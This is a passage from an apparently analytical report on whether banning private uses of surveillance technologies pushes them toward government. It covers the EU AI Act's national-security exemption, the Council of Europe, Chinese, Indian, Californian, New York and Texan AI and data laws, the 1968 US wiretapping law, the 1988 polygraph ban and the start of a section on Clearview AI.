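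The intelligence service can use all three parts. Other customers can still buy live matching and emotion recognition in some form, but only the scraped database is open to the intelligence service and closed to the other three. If the Act moves any part of this product towards the state, it is most likely the database. But Vogiatzoglou points out that data protection law still applies when private companies originally collected the personal data, so the service might have trouble using the database lawfully.

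### How governments secured the exemption

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and member states and the European Parliament then negotiated the text. Investigate Europe obtained more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors. On 18 November 2022 France's representative told the others that they must keep the exclusion of security and defence "at all costs". Eight other governments, including those of Italy, Sweden, Finland and Hungary, later backed France. A source on the Parliament's side said that this was one of the toughest battles of the negotiation and that their side lost it.

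The governments argued, as Recital 24 does, that the EU treaties leave national security to each member state and that international law is better suited to governing the use of lethal force. Constantino and van der Linden find some support for this in Dutch law, which already requires the intelligence services to use accurate data and trustworthy algorithms. In a country with such rules, the Act might only have duplicated them. But they doubt that the argument works for member states whose intelligence services have a record of questionable practices.

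Governments also argued that the police needed particular tools. France wanted to keep the ability to search for people involved in violent extremism or posing a terrorist risk by a badge or accessory that showed their religious belief or political opinion. The final Act bans sorting people by their biometric data to infer such beliefs, but exempts the categorising of biometric data in law enforcement. Spain's ambassador defended software that predicts crime as an important police tool. The Act bans such predictions about a person only if they are based solely on profiling or personality traits. Denmark's ambassador wanted any ban on emotion recognition to be proportionate and to apply only where there was a risk of discrimination.

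In November 2023 the French delegation added a commercial argument, warning that companies might relocate to regions "where fundamental rights did not play a role" if the Act didn't permit wider use of these technologies. This is a kind of displacement argument, but it concerns companies moving abroad and gives no reason to think they would have turned to security agencies at home.

Police officers also lobbied, through the European Clearing Board, an informal group that senior officers set up. According to a document that Statewatch obtained, the group's lobbying led to "important changes in the Council position on the AI Act", including on face recognition and on the duty to publish which AI systems the police use. One document is weak evidence of how much the lobbying changed, but the closed register suggests that the police got much of what they wanted on the publication duty.

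Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital-rights lawyer, told Investigate Europe that he expects the exemptions to have little effect in practice, because national constitutions still protect people from the state.

### Whether the exemption conflicts with EU case law

The exemption may not survive in its present form. Vogiatzoglou argues that it contradicts *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 judgment of the Court of Justice on rules that made telecoms companies store their customers' data for national security. On her reading, the Court limited the national security exception to what the state does itself, so EU law applies when a government imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law covers. Article 2(3), however, exempts private and public bodies alike. She adds that governments had already responded to the judgment in 2021 by trying to write nearly the same exception into a proposed law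 on electronic privacy. The Court's case law on the treaties ranks above ordinary legislation, so it would override the Act.

She hedges her claim with "arguably", and there is a reasonable reply. The Court was deciding how far existing privacy laws reached and whether the treaty excluded national security measures from them. It didn't decide that every new EU law must reach as far as the treaties allow. The EU could have chosen to write an AI law that doesn't cover some private activity. In that case the judgment shows that the treaties didn't require such a broad exemption, which is how Constantino and van der Linden read it, but it doesn't show that the exemption is unlawful.

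A company that built a security-only product would be investing in a system that it could sell to almost nobody else, under an exemption that the Court might narrow. That uncertainty makes the Article 2(3) exemption less valuable than it looks, at least until somebody brings a case.

### Why early moves into defence can't reflect compliance costs already due

Most of the Act's expensive duties haven't started. The July 2026 amendments postponed the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Act lists these systems by use, such as recruitment, credit scoring and education, and the National Law Review notes that law enforcement systems are among them. The requirements for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start in August 2028.

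A company that left civilian customers for defence in 2025 or 2026 may therefore have done so because it expected high-risk duties, but those duties didn't yet bind it. Some companies will have spent money preparing early, but moving to defence wouldn't recover that money, so only the costs still to come could give a company a reason to leave.

This reasoning doesn't apply to the parts of the Act already in force. Most of the bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and makers of general-purpose AI models have had duties since August 2025. A company that sold emotion recognition to employers lost that market when the bans took effect. If it began selling to an intelligence service a few months later, the ban would be a plausible cause.

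Expected costs are also a weaker motive than they seem, because a company can avoid them more cheaply by putting its product on the civilian market before December 2027 and leaving the design unchanged. The postponement gave companies another sixteen months to do this. The option is of little use to a company that redesigns its system every year.

None of the works discussed here measures whether suppliers switched customers because of the Act. Vogiatzoglou reasons from incentives, Investigate Europe and Statewatch document lobbying, and Besliu names companies that serve both markets without showing that the Act led them to do so. The postponement would let a researcher test this by comparing European companies whose civilian products count as high-risk with similar companies whose products don't, and tracking how much each sells to defence and security customers. If expected compliance costs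 were driving the first group towards defence, its shift should have slowed relative to the second once a delay looked likely. Rising European defence spending would affect both groups, so the comparison could separate its effect from that of the rules if defence buyers wanted both kinds of product equally.

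## Do other AI laws exempt the state, or bind it more tightly?

Laws that bind only private bodies are less common than the Illinois biometric law might suggest. Of six other laws and treaties on AI or personal data, only two leave out public bodies more or less entirely. Both are American state laws on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), and they restrict companies very lightly. A Council of Europe treaty and a Texas law are in some respects stricter with the state than with companies. China and India regulate both, but make exceptions for the police and the security services.

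### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention is aimed primarily at the state (Council of Europe, 2024). Under Article 3, a country that joins must apply the treaty to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors "acting on their behalf". Working for the state therefore brings a contractor under the treaty's rules, whereas in Illinois it would exempt the contractor from the biometric law.

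For other private actors, a country must address the risks in keeping with the treaty's purpose, but it can choose how. It declares either that it will apply the treaty's principles to them or that it will take "other appropriate measures", and it can amend that declaration at any time. The European Commission (2025), proposing that the EU join, drafted a declaration that would apply the principles to companies through the AI Act and other EU law. Another country could put its ministries under the full treaty and try to meet its obligations on private actors with much weaker measures. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the treaty's handling of public and private users to the setting in which governments negotiated it. The Council of Europe's older human-rights treaties mainly protect people against the state, so it is not surprising that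 this one binds the state more tightly.

The Council of Europe's AI treaty excludes national defence. Countries "shall not be required" to apply it to national security, but they may choose to. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), a post on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, calls this a blanket exemption and notes that it covers any type of body. The exemption therefore depends on an activity's purpose rather than on who carries it out. It is looser than the EU AI Act's exemption because activities need only be "related to" national security. The treaty still covers ordinary policing unless a government classes it as national security.

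The exempt activities must still respect international human rights law, but governments have to do that anyway. The treaty takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it.

### China and India

China's rules on face recognition, in force since 1 June 2025, apply to anyone who uses the technology on people in China, except for research and the training of algorithms. The internet regulator issued them jointly with the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. Cameras with face recognition may be installed in public places only if they are necessary for public security and marked with signs.

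That condition depends on purpose, so on paper it applies equally to a police force and a shopping centre. In practice, the police will meet it almost automatically. A shopping centre might meet it for cameras that look for known thieves, but is unlikely to for cameras that recognise returning customers. Under China's general privacy law, state bodies also don't need consent to handle data that their legal duties require, and they don't have to tell people about it if notice would obstruct those duties.

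A Chinese company that loses its marketing customers under these rules can still sell to private customers who want the cameras for security. This weakens any pressure to sell to the state instead, but it also gives shops a reason to claim that cameras they want for marketing are for security.

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 isn't an AI law, but it covers the personal data that many AI systems search or learn from. It binds both companies and public bodies. One exemption in section 17 applies by purpose, covering data used to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute offences. A bank and a police unit investigating the same fraud are both exempt from most of the Act's duties for that work, though both must keep the data secure.

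A much broader exemption is open only to the state. The central government can name any state body and exempt it from the whole Act in the interests of India's sovereignty, security, foreign relations or public order. This is a user exemption that the government grants for a listed purpose. Public order is a wider ground than national security. If a named body passes records to the central government, the government can process them outside the Act too.

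Section 17 does not separately exempt contractors, but they may not need an exemption, because the Act puts its duties on whoever decides why and how to process the data. A company that only processes data for an exempt agency would have almost no duties of its own.

A face-search company that could no longer lawfully serve Indian shops might therefore find a named agency willing to buy, and that agency would be exempt. But these agencies had no general data protection law to follow before 2023 either. Section 17 lets the government preserve a freedom they already had, so their use of such tools wouldn't by itself be evidence of displacement. The main duties and section 17 both take effect in May 2027, under the government's notice of November 2025.

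### California and New York

The two American laws on frontier AI come closest to the private-only pattern. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, amended in March 2026 to copy much of California's wording, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks and sending the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models.

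New York's Act defines a "person" as an individual, a company or "any other nongovernmental organization". A public agency that trained its own frontier model would not count as a developer, so this is a user exemption. The Act separately exempts academic research at New York universities and Empire AI, a public-private research consortium. California's Act uses "person" without defining it, but American courts usually presume that an undefined "person" excludes the government, so the result is probably the same. The revenue test also fits companies much better than agencies.

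Both laws exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definition of catastrophic risk. Suppose a company sells a model to the military, which lawfully lets the model carry out cyberattacks with little human supervision. The company's risk assessments don't have to include the danger from those attacks, though they would have to include the danger of a criminal gang using the model in the same way. The exemption doesn't cover unlawful federal activity or anything done by state or city police.

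These laws still apply to a developer that sells to the government. Under both, deployment includes making a model available to a third party for use, and an agency is presumably a third party. So a company that built a new model only for federal customers would have to publish a report on it by the time it handed the model over.

California and New York differ when a federal contract requires secrecy. Under section 5(d) of *California SB 53* (2025), the Act doesn't apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a contract forbids the developer to tell anyone outside the agency about a serious safety incident, the developer doesn't owe California the report normally due within 15 days. It still owes the report if the contract doesn't mention incidents. New York has no such clause. It lets developers redact parts of their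 published documents for national security, but they must still report the incident to the state regulator within 72 hours unless federal law overrides the duty.

California's clause exempts contractors, and an agency and a developer can widen the exemption by writing more secrecy into their contract. It still gives developers little reason to seek federal work, because the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the revenue at which the main duties begin. Neither California's law nor New York's forbids companies to release a model because it is dangerous. The original New York Act banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the 2026 amendments removed that ban, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two Acts. Because these laws barely restrict private use, they can push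 little of it toward the state.

### Texas

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since 1 January 2026, contains two bans that bind only a "governmental entity", not companies. One prohibits social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or personal characteristics in ways that lead to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment, or that infringe their rights. For example, a city could not refuse someone a permit because software had given them a low score for attending protests. A private landlord who used the same software would not breach this ban, although other laws might apply.

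The other ban stops an agency from using AI to identify a particular person without consent, either from biometric data or by gathering images from the internet and other public sources. It applies only if the gathering would infringe a right the person has under other law. The Act's definition of biometric data also excludes anything generated from a photograph or video, so a police force that compares a camera image with its own mugshots seems to escape the ban.

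The Act covers state and local bodies, but not public universities or hospital districts. It doesn't apply to federal agencies, so CBP can run face recognition searches in Texas as it does elsewhere. The public bodies it covers must also tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, even if that is obvious. The only private bodies with that duty under the Act are health care providers. The Act's other bans, including those on AI meant to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully, also apply to companies.

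Enforcement may be weak when a state agency breaks the law. Only the attorney general can bring a case under the Act, and the attorney general also represents state agencies in court. The agency first gets 60 days to correct the violation, and a resident it has wrongly scored cannot sue under the Act.

The same Act loosened the rules for companies. Texas already required consent before anyone captured a person's face geometry or fingerprint for a commercial purpose. The Act exempted AI systems that prevent or detect fraud, security incidents or "any other illegal activity". A Texas shop can therefore scan for known shoplifters without asking its customers, while an Illinois shop would need a signed release from each of them. Companies that sell face recognition in Texas can still sell to shops, so the Act doesn't push them to replace lost sales by selling to the police.

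### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could remove many of the states' AI rules for companies while leaving their rules for state agencies in place. Congress has already failed at least twice to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, according to *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. President Trump ordered a new plan in December 2025, and the White House released it in March 2026. The plan asks Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*. States would keep their laws on fraud, child protection and consumer protection, as well as their rules on their own use of AI. The rules on their own use include those on procurement, according to *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework* from the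 law firm Steptoe.

If Congress followed the plan, Texas could probably keep its bans on its own agencies, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be at risk. A state could still write safety conditions into its own AI contracts, but those would bind only companies that wanted the contracts. Federal agencies would face no new constraints, because separate federal rules govern their use of AI.

Lawmakers have drafted several proposals to override state AI laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) specifies that the draft targets laws on AI development, which is what the California and New York Acts regulate. In September,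 Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state AI laws but also give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Congress had dozens of AI bills to consider that month, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. None of the proposals to override state law had passed by then, so states kept control of both their companies and their own procurement.

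### Which part of the state the laws exempt

| Law | Who must comply | Main exemptions | Form | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Public bodies and their contractors; each country chooses how to cover other private bodies | National security (optional); national defence | Purpose | Open for signature since September 2024 |
| China, face recognition rules | Anyone using the technology | Research and algorithm training; cameras for public security allowed | Purpose | In force since June 2025 |
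| India, data protection act | Companies and public bodies | Agencies the government names; crime investigation | User; purpose | Main duties due in May 2027 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, probably only private ones | Lawful federal activity; conflicting federal contracts | User; contractor | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Private frontier developers | Public bodies; lawful federal activity | User | Takes effect in January 2027 |
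| Texas, 2025 AI law | State and local bodies (two bans); companies too (other bans) | Companies, from the two bans; public universities | User | In force since January 2026 |

Six laws are a small sample. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers 101 laws, guidelines and strategies from places with no frontier developer of their own, including the EU, Brazil, India, Japan and the United Kingdom. It excludes every instrument on defence or national security, explaining that exemptions like the one in the EU AI Act "recur across the sample" and that governments often don't publish the rules that apply instead, so researchers can't tell whether such rules exist. The paper doesn't count these exemptions, so this is an informed observation based on reading the texts, not a measured frequency.

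By their count, public authorities carry 46% of the duties to assess large-scale risks from general-purpose AI. Most of those duties concern risk registers, coordination centres and future monitoring of the technology, and none requires an assessment before a model's release. The figure therefore doesn't show that governments mostly regulate themselves, since a government can keep a risk register without accepting any limit on what its own agencies do with AI. Brazil went further with a binding 2025 resolution that places duties on courts when they adopt AI themselves.

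The study also suggests that companies in most of these places have few binding rules on general-purpose AI to escape. Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Narrower laws on face recognition or personal data may restrict companies more, but the study covers them only where they deal with general-purpose AI.

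Bans on particular uses of AI outnumber bans on particular capabilities by nearly four to one. Lawmakers can easily write exemptions into a ban on a use by leaving out certain users or purposes. A ban on a capability would keep the product from everyone, including the state, unless lawmakers added an exemption.

Legislators mostly exempt the state's security functions, not the state as a whole. The New York and Illinois laws, which regulate companies that train frontier models or collect biometric data, have the broadest exemptions for public bodies. Laws on how AI affects people usually cover civilian public bodies, and sometimes bind them first or more strictly. Texas agencies have to disclose their chatbots, and the EU AI Act gives public bodies duties that most companies don't have. The police fall between security agencies and civilian bodies. The Council of Europe's treaty covers them,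 but policing readily counts as a valid purpose under China's rules, and India's government can exempt the police on grounds of public order.

A company that loses its private customers therefore can't count on state agencies in general to replace them. A court or a benefits office may face stricter rules than those customers did. The exempt buyers are mainly armed forces and intelligence services, and in some countries the police. Most of them were free to buy the technology before anyone restricted private use, and they are the least likely to publish what they buy.

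## What happened when wiretapping and lie detectors were closed to private users?

Congress closed wiretapping to most private users in 1968 and lie detectors in 1988, but left both open to the government. Police wiretapping grew after 1968, but the same statute gave the police a clear legal right to tap phones, which explains the growth at least as well as the ban on private tapping. The 1988 law is a cleaner test because it gave government employers no new powers. The figures suggest that at most a small part of the testing it ended moved to the state.

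### Wiretapping before 1968

Much early American wiretapping was private. In *The Listeners*, a history of the practice, Brian Hochman describes swindlers who tapped telegraph lines to cheat at horse racing and on the stock market. Later, detectives tapped phones for divorce cases. In 1950s New York, private investigators tapped more lines to monitor cheating spouses than the police did to gather evidence of crime, according to The Nation's review of the book, *What Was the Wiretap?*

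The police had been tapping phones for decades too. By 1916 the New York City force was tapping hundreds of phones a year, according to another review, in The New Republic, and federal agents later used taps against bootleggers. The law was unclear. A 1934 statute said that nobody could "intercept any communication and divulge or publish" it without the sender's permission, which could mean that tapping was illegal only if the listener also passed on what he heard. The Supreme Court chose the stricter reading in 1937, but police tapping continued. Police often had what Hochman calls a "gentleman's agreement" with the local phone company that let them tap lines without leaving written records, so any count of police taps before 1968 is unreliable.

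In 1965 Harold Lipset, a private detective, showed a Senate subcommittee a martini glass with a recording device hidden in a fake olive, and ended by playing back his own opening statement. Senator Edward Long, who had invited him, wanted to stop both police and private wiretapping, and in 1967 President Johnson called for an end to all wiretapping except for national security. After riots that summer changed the politics, conservatives led by Senator John McClellan added police wiretapping powers to a large crime bill, which Congress passed in 1968.

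### What the 1968 law banned and allowed

Title III, the wiretapping part of the law, made private tapping a crime and let the police tap phones with a judge's warrant. The police first had to try other ways of getting the evidence. In an emergency, they could listen for 48 hours without a warrant.

Section 2512 of Title III, the ban on eavesdropping devices, exempts governments, their contractors and phone companies. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, also forbids possessing or shipping a device whose design makes it "primarily useful" for secret interception. The maximum penalty is five years in prison. The Department of Justice's *Scope of 18 U.S.C § 2512 Prohibitions*, a note for prosecutors, lists devices that Congress had in mind, including a transmitter in a martini olive and microphones disguised as a wristwatch, a fountain pen and a stapler.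 Congress did not mean to ban the directional microphones that broadcasters use at sports events. Because the ban depends on what a device is mainly useful for, sellers have a reason to give a bug an innocent main use.

The contractor exemption let a manufacturer that lost its private customers keep making bugs for the police, which seems like a strong push towards the state, but the wording limited how actively the manufacturer could seek that business. The exemption covers making and selling the devices but not advertising them. Congress didn't add an exception for advertisements sent solely to phone companies and authorised agencies until 1997. A private firm also needs a contract before the government exemption applies, so as the section is worded, it can't build up a stock of bugs and then look for a police buyer.

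### Police wiretapping after 1968

The Nation reports that warrants for taps and bugs increased fivefold at both state and federal level in the years after the law. The New Republic reports that wiretapping under Title III remained rare in the 1970s, when the police used it mainly against gambling. Both can be true if the number of warrants was small to begin with. Some of the new warrants probably covered taps that the police would once have placed without any paperwork. In that case, warrants rose faster than tapping did, by an unknown amount.

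Police wiretapping grew again in the 1980s. Federal phone taps rose by 23% in 1982, the year President Reagan announced a new campaign against drugs, and by another 40% in 1984. By 2014, nearly 90% of American wiretap work concerned drugs. The 1968 ban on private tapping can hardly explain a rise that began fourteen years later, with the drug campaign. Wiretapping was also expensive. One operation against a union leader in the late 1970s cost more than $1 million and picked up the calls of more than 2,000 people. Police demand therefore depended heavily on budgets and on how seriously politicians took a crime.

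Private demand also seems unlikely to have moved to the police. A husband who can't hire a detective to tap his wife's phone can't ask the police to do it, whereas a shopkeeper with footage of a thief can go to them for help.

Because the private ban and the police powers came in the same Act, a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects. Comparing states that gave their police this power at different dates would partly solve the problem. California, for example, did not legalise police wiretaps until 1988, according to Reason's *In The Listeners, Brian Hochman Details History of Eavesdropping*, so for twenty years private users there faced the federal ban while the state's own police had no authority to tap. If police taps rose only after each state authorised them, the new power would be the likely cause. The comparison couldn't measure the effect of the private ban, which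 applied everywhere at once, and it would miss illegal police taps.

The ban might have increased police wiretapping through politics rather than the market. Privacy advocates welcomed the restrictions on private tapping, although the police powers in the same bill went beyond Senator Long's worst fears. If the private ban won votes for the bill, it helped the police get those powers, but there is little evidence that it did. Hochman says the bill passed because few lawmakers wanted to obstruct the biggest public safety bill in decades after the riots and the assassination of Robert Kennedy. If so, it would have passed without the private ban.

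The share of Americans who approved of police wiretapping with a warrant also rose, from 46% in the late 1960s to nearly 70% by 1974. Closing the private trade may have helped by making wiretapping look like police work rather than something seedy private detectives did. Hochman attributes the rise to law-and-order politics, and the polls can't separate the two explanations.

### The private market in disguised devices

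It isn't clear how much private wiretapping fell. Reason reports that the government did little to enforce the ban and that a consumer market in surveillance devices developed. Sellers offered wiretapping equipment as "answering machines" and remote listening devices as "baby monitors". An answering machine has an innocent main use, so the label may have helped sellers argue that their devices were not "primarily useful" for eavesdropping.

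Weak enforcement also makes displacement less likely. A manufacturer that can relabel its product and keep selling to the public has little need to look for police customers. If private use barely fell, most of the growth in police wiretapping must have had some other cause.

### The lie-detector law of 1988

A polygraph, the usual kind of lie detector, records a person's breathing, heart activity and the electrical response of the skin while an examiner asks questions. The examiner then judges from changes in these readings whether the person was lying. By the 1980s, as many as 2 million Americans a year were taking polygraph tests, mostly in the private sector, according to Handler, Honts and colleagues in *Integration of Pre-Employment Polygraph Screening into the Police Selection Process*.

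The Employee Polygraph Protection Act, in force since 27 December 1988, forbids most private employers to require, request or suggest a lie-detector test, or to use the results of one. The Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #36* (2008) lists a few exceptions for polygraphs. Any employer may ask a worker to take one if it reasonably suspects the worker of involvement in a theft or similar loss. Companies that handle controlled drugs and some security firms may also test job applicants.

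Meesig and Horvath (1995), in *A National Survey of Practices, Policies and Evaluative Comments*, call the Act's exemption for government employers ironic, because the bill ostensibly began with Congress's concern about growing use of the polygraph on federal employees. They also report that the Act greatly reduced polygraph screening by private employers, but give no count.

This law still applies to private employers with government contracts. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Application of the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* (1991), the exemption for public employers covers only their own staff. A defence contractor can't use the national security exemption to test its engineers, but the federal government can test them for counterintelligence purposes. The Act may therefore have moved some tests of contractors' staff from the firms to the state.

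The same regulations cover employers who turn to the police. If a shop reports a theft and the police decide to give its staff lie detector tests, the shop can let them do so on its premises or during working hours, but it can't pay for the tests or receive the results. The police can still use the tests to find the thief, but these rules largely prevent employers from replacing private tests with police ones.

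### Police screening before and after the ban

Police forces use polygraphs to screen would-be officers. Meesig and Horvath sent questionnaires to 699 of the country's largest police agencies, starting in August 1989, eight months after the ban. Of the 626 that replied, 62% had active screening programmes, 7% had dropped theirs and 31% had never had one. Horvath published the same figures earlier in *Polygraphic Screening of Candidates for Police Work in Large Police Agencies* (1993).

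A survey taken just after a ban can't show whether police use had risen, let alone whether the ban had caused a rise. The 62% might have been 60% or 64% a year earlier. Meesig and Horvath collected older surveys, which give a rough idea of the trend.

| Survey | Agencies covered | Replies | Share screening applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | State police; cities of 100,000 people or more | 116 | 16% |
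| 1973 | State, county and city forces with 50 or more officers | 493 | 31% |
| 1981 | State, county and city forces with 100 or more officers | 508 | 44% |
| 1989–90 | State police; large county forces; cities of 50,000 people or more | 626 | 62% |

Police use of lie detectors for screening had been spreading for a quarter of a century before Congress acted. The share of agencies using them rose by 13 percentage points between 1973 and 1981, and by 18 points over the next eight years. At the earlier pace, it would have reached about 57% by 1989, 5 points below what the survey that year found. That gap could easily come from differences in which agencies each survey covered. Most of the 18-point rise probably came before the ban, since agencies had had only eight months to react to it. Two smaller surveys, published in 1990 and 1991, found 56% and 75%, which shows how much the result depends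 on the sample.

The number of tests also fits steady growth. The average large agency with a programme ran 779 screening tests over the five years before it answered, including 176 in the last twelve months. The last year's total was about 17% above the average for the first four years, which was about 151. Growth of 6% or 7% a year throughout would produce the same gap. Agencies that started screening partway through the period would also have pulled down the earlier average.

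Only 4% of the large police agencies that had never used the polygraph planned to start within three years. In Meesig and Horvath's 1991 survey of small agencies, 5% of non-users had such plans. In three surveys from 1962 to 1983, between 14% and 27% of non-users were considering it, though considering is a weaker commitment than planning.

One figure, the share of police agencies using outside examiners, does fit displacement. In a 1982 survey, 18% of police agencies with screening programmes hired an outside firm to run the tests. In 1989–90, 30% of large agencies with programmes used outside examiners, most of them commercial. Commercial examiners had just lost most of their private customers, and police work was an obvious replacement. But the two surveys covered different kinds of agencies, and the change could have come at any point between them. The questionnaire had no question about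 whether examiners had become cheaper or easier to hire.

The American Polygraph Association, of which Horvath is a past president, helped pay for the survey. That is a reason to be careful with the survey's finding that police forces trust the polygraph, but less of a reason to doubt its count of the forces that use it.

### How much testing could have moved to the state

The police market for lie detector tests was much smaller than the private one, which limits how large the displacement ratio can have been. The large agencies that replied ran 67,278 screening tests in their last twelve months. With estimates for the large agencies that didn't reply and the thousands of small ones outside the sample, the total is roughly 100,000 police screening tests a year. Suppose the ban ended 1 million private tests a year, which is a cautious assumption if most of the 2 million people tested were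 in the private sector. Even if the ban had caused every police screening test in the country, the ratio would be about 0.1.

The real figure must be much lower, because police forces were already running most of those tests before 1988. Counting only the increase over the earlier four-year average, for large and small agencies together, gives about 17,000 extra tests and a ratio of about 0.02. Even these figures include ordinary growth that would have happened without the ban. The estimate leaves out polygraph tests in criminal investigations, which could have risen if employers reported more thefts to the police. It also covers only the first years after the ban.

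The ratio is low because the state had little use for the tests that private employers gave up. A retailer screening cashiers might test thousands of people, but a police force tests its own applicants, and a ban on testing cashiers doesn't give the police more applicants to test. Handler and colleagues call the US government "arguably the largest user" of the polygraph today, but that could be mostly because the ban removed much of the private testing.

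A better test would compare states. By 1988 more than 30 states had laws regulating polygraph screening, and where those laws already barred private employers from testing, the federal Act changed little. If banning employers from testing shifted polygraph use to the police, police screening should have grown faster after 1988 in states where the ban was new.

Some state laws do bar the police from using polygraph screening. Among the large agencies that had dropped it, 47% gave such a law as a reason, more than gave any other reason.

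### Federal testing since 1988

Congress limited some government polygraph testing at the same time as it restricted employers. According to the Department of Defense's *Annual Polygraph Report to Congress* for fiscal 1998, Congress capped the department's counterintelligence screening at 10,000 tests a year from 1988 to 1990 and at 5,000 a year from 1991. The cap exempted several intelligence agencies and some code and reconnaissance work. In fiscal 1998 the department ran 7,461 screening tests, of which 4,725 were exempt. Its total for the year, including criminal investigations and other uses, was 10,954 tests. That total excludes the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs spy satellites.

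Testing grew much faster after 2002. The Federation of American Scientists reported 11,566 tests in fiscal 2002 and 24,206 in 2011, again without those two agencies. With them, the 2011 total was 43,434. The total had grown by only about 6% between 1998 and 2002. The doubling came long after the ban on private employers and soon after the attacks of September 2001, so national security is a much more likely cause than the 1988 Act. Even if the Act were the cause, the increase of about 12,600 tests would equal only about 1% of a million lost private tests.

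Other government programmes have both expanded and cut polygraph testing. The FBI began testing all its job applicants in the 1990s, mainly about drug use, according to Meesig and Horvath. *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (Cumming, 2007) reports that the department ended general polygraph screening of its applicants and employees in October 2006. Four years earlier the National Academy of Sciences had questioned the polygraph's accuracy, and some members of Congress had urged the department to stop using it as a general screening tool.

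### Private employers turn to written tests

Shop owners who could no longer use polygraphs still wanted to know which applicants might steal. They could give applicants written honesty tests instead, because the regulations don't count these as lie detectors. Some of these tests contain direct questions about theft. Others assess an applicant's character through seemingly unrelated questions, such as how often the applicant blushes.

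The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990), written for Congress, estimated that 5,000 to 6,000 American businesses used integrity tests. It reported that the polygraph ban had boosted the tests' marketing and was "widely believed" to have renewed employers' interest in them. It gave no figure for the years before the ban, so the size of the switch from polygraphs to integrity tests is unknown. The ban is still a plausible cause of the renewed interest, because the tests were cheap and served the same purpose as the polygraph.

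The Office did not think existing research showed whether the tests could predict dishonesty. In the theft studies it examined, between 73% and 97% of the people who failed were never found to have stolen from their employer. The test publishers replied that most theft goes undetected, so some of those people may have been thieves. The Office also worried that a test that gives the same person the same score each time could shut an honest applicant out of job after job. The polygraph ban may therefore have helped workers less than the fall in polygraph tests suggests. This drawback comes from substitution within the private sector and would exist even if no testing had moved to the state.

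### The three parts of the claim

The two cases differ most on oversight. The 1968 law probably improved oversight of police wiretapping. Before the law, police could tap a line through an informal arrangement with the phone company. Afterwards they usually needed a judge's warrant, which also left a record. The improvement came from the law's warrant rules, which Congress could have passed without banning private wiretapping.

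A person whose polygraph test moved from a private employer to the police would have lost protection. Where the 1988 Act still allows a private test, the person must receive written notice of their rights, may refuse or stop the test, and can sue an employer that breaks the rules. The Act gives police applicants none of these rights, and 92% of the large agencies with a policy on refusals automatically rejected anyone who refused. Congress and outside scientists restrained some federal testing. But the NSA's figures for 1998 were classified, and the public learned of the Defense Department's 2011 total only because a reporter obtained a study the department had not cleared for release.

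| Part of the claim | Wiretapping, 1968 | Lie detectors, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Private use fell | Unclear, because enforcement was weak and sellers disguised their devices | Yes, though some employers probably switched to written tests |
| Government use rose because of the ban | Use rose, but the same law authorised it | Little sign of it; a ratio of about 0.02 on early police figures, and 0.1 at the very most |
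| Oversight became worse | No; police taps now usually needed a warrant | Yes for any test that moved to the police, but few can have done so |

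## Did restricting Clearview AI's private sales move its face search to government?

Clearview's federal contracts provide little evidence that the restrictions moved face search to government. Lawsuits pushed the company to drop its private customers in 2020, when it already served many more public bodies than companies, and its largest known federal contract came five years later, under a new president. The effect on local police is harder to judge. They probably supply most of Clearview's revenue, but there is no public yearly count of their searches. The lawsuits did leave government as the company's only market, and an exemption in Illinois law gave it a legal reason to sell to government.

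### How an Illinois law reached a New York company

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, when companies were testing finger-scan payments at grocery stores, petrol stations and school cafeterias. The legislature reasoned that a person can change a stolen social security number but not a fingerprint. The Act requires notice and a signed release, and it forbids private entities to sell or otherwise profit from anyone's biometric data, even if the person consents.

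The Act lets anyone "aggrieved" by a violation sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose, or for their actual losses if those are larger, according to the text published by the Illinois General Assembly. A court can also order the company to stop. At $1,000 each, claims from a million Illinois residents would total $1 billion. Clearview's investors valued the company at $130 million in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI targets US federal govt facial recognition contracts with new co-CEOs*.

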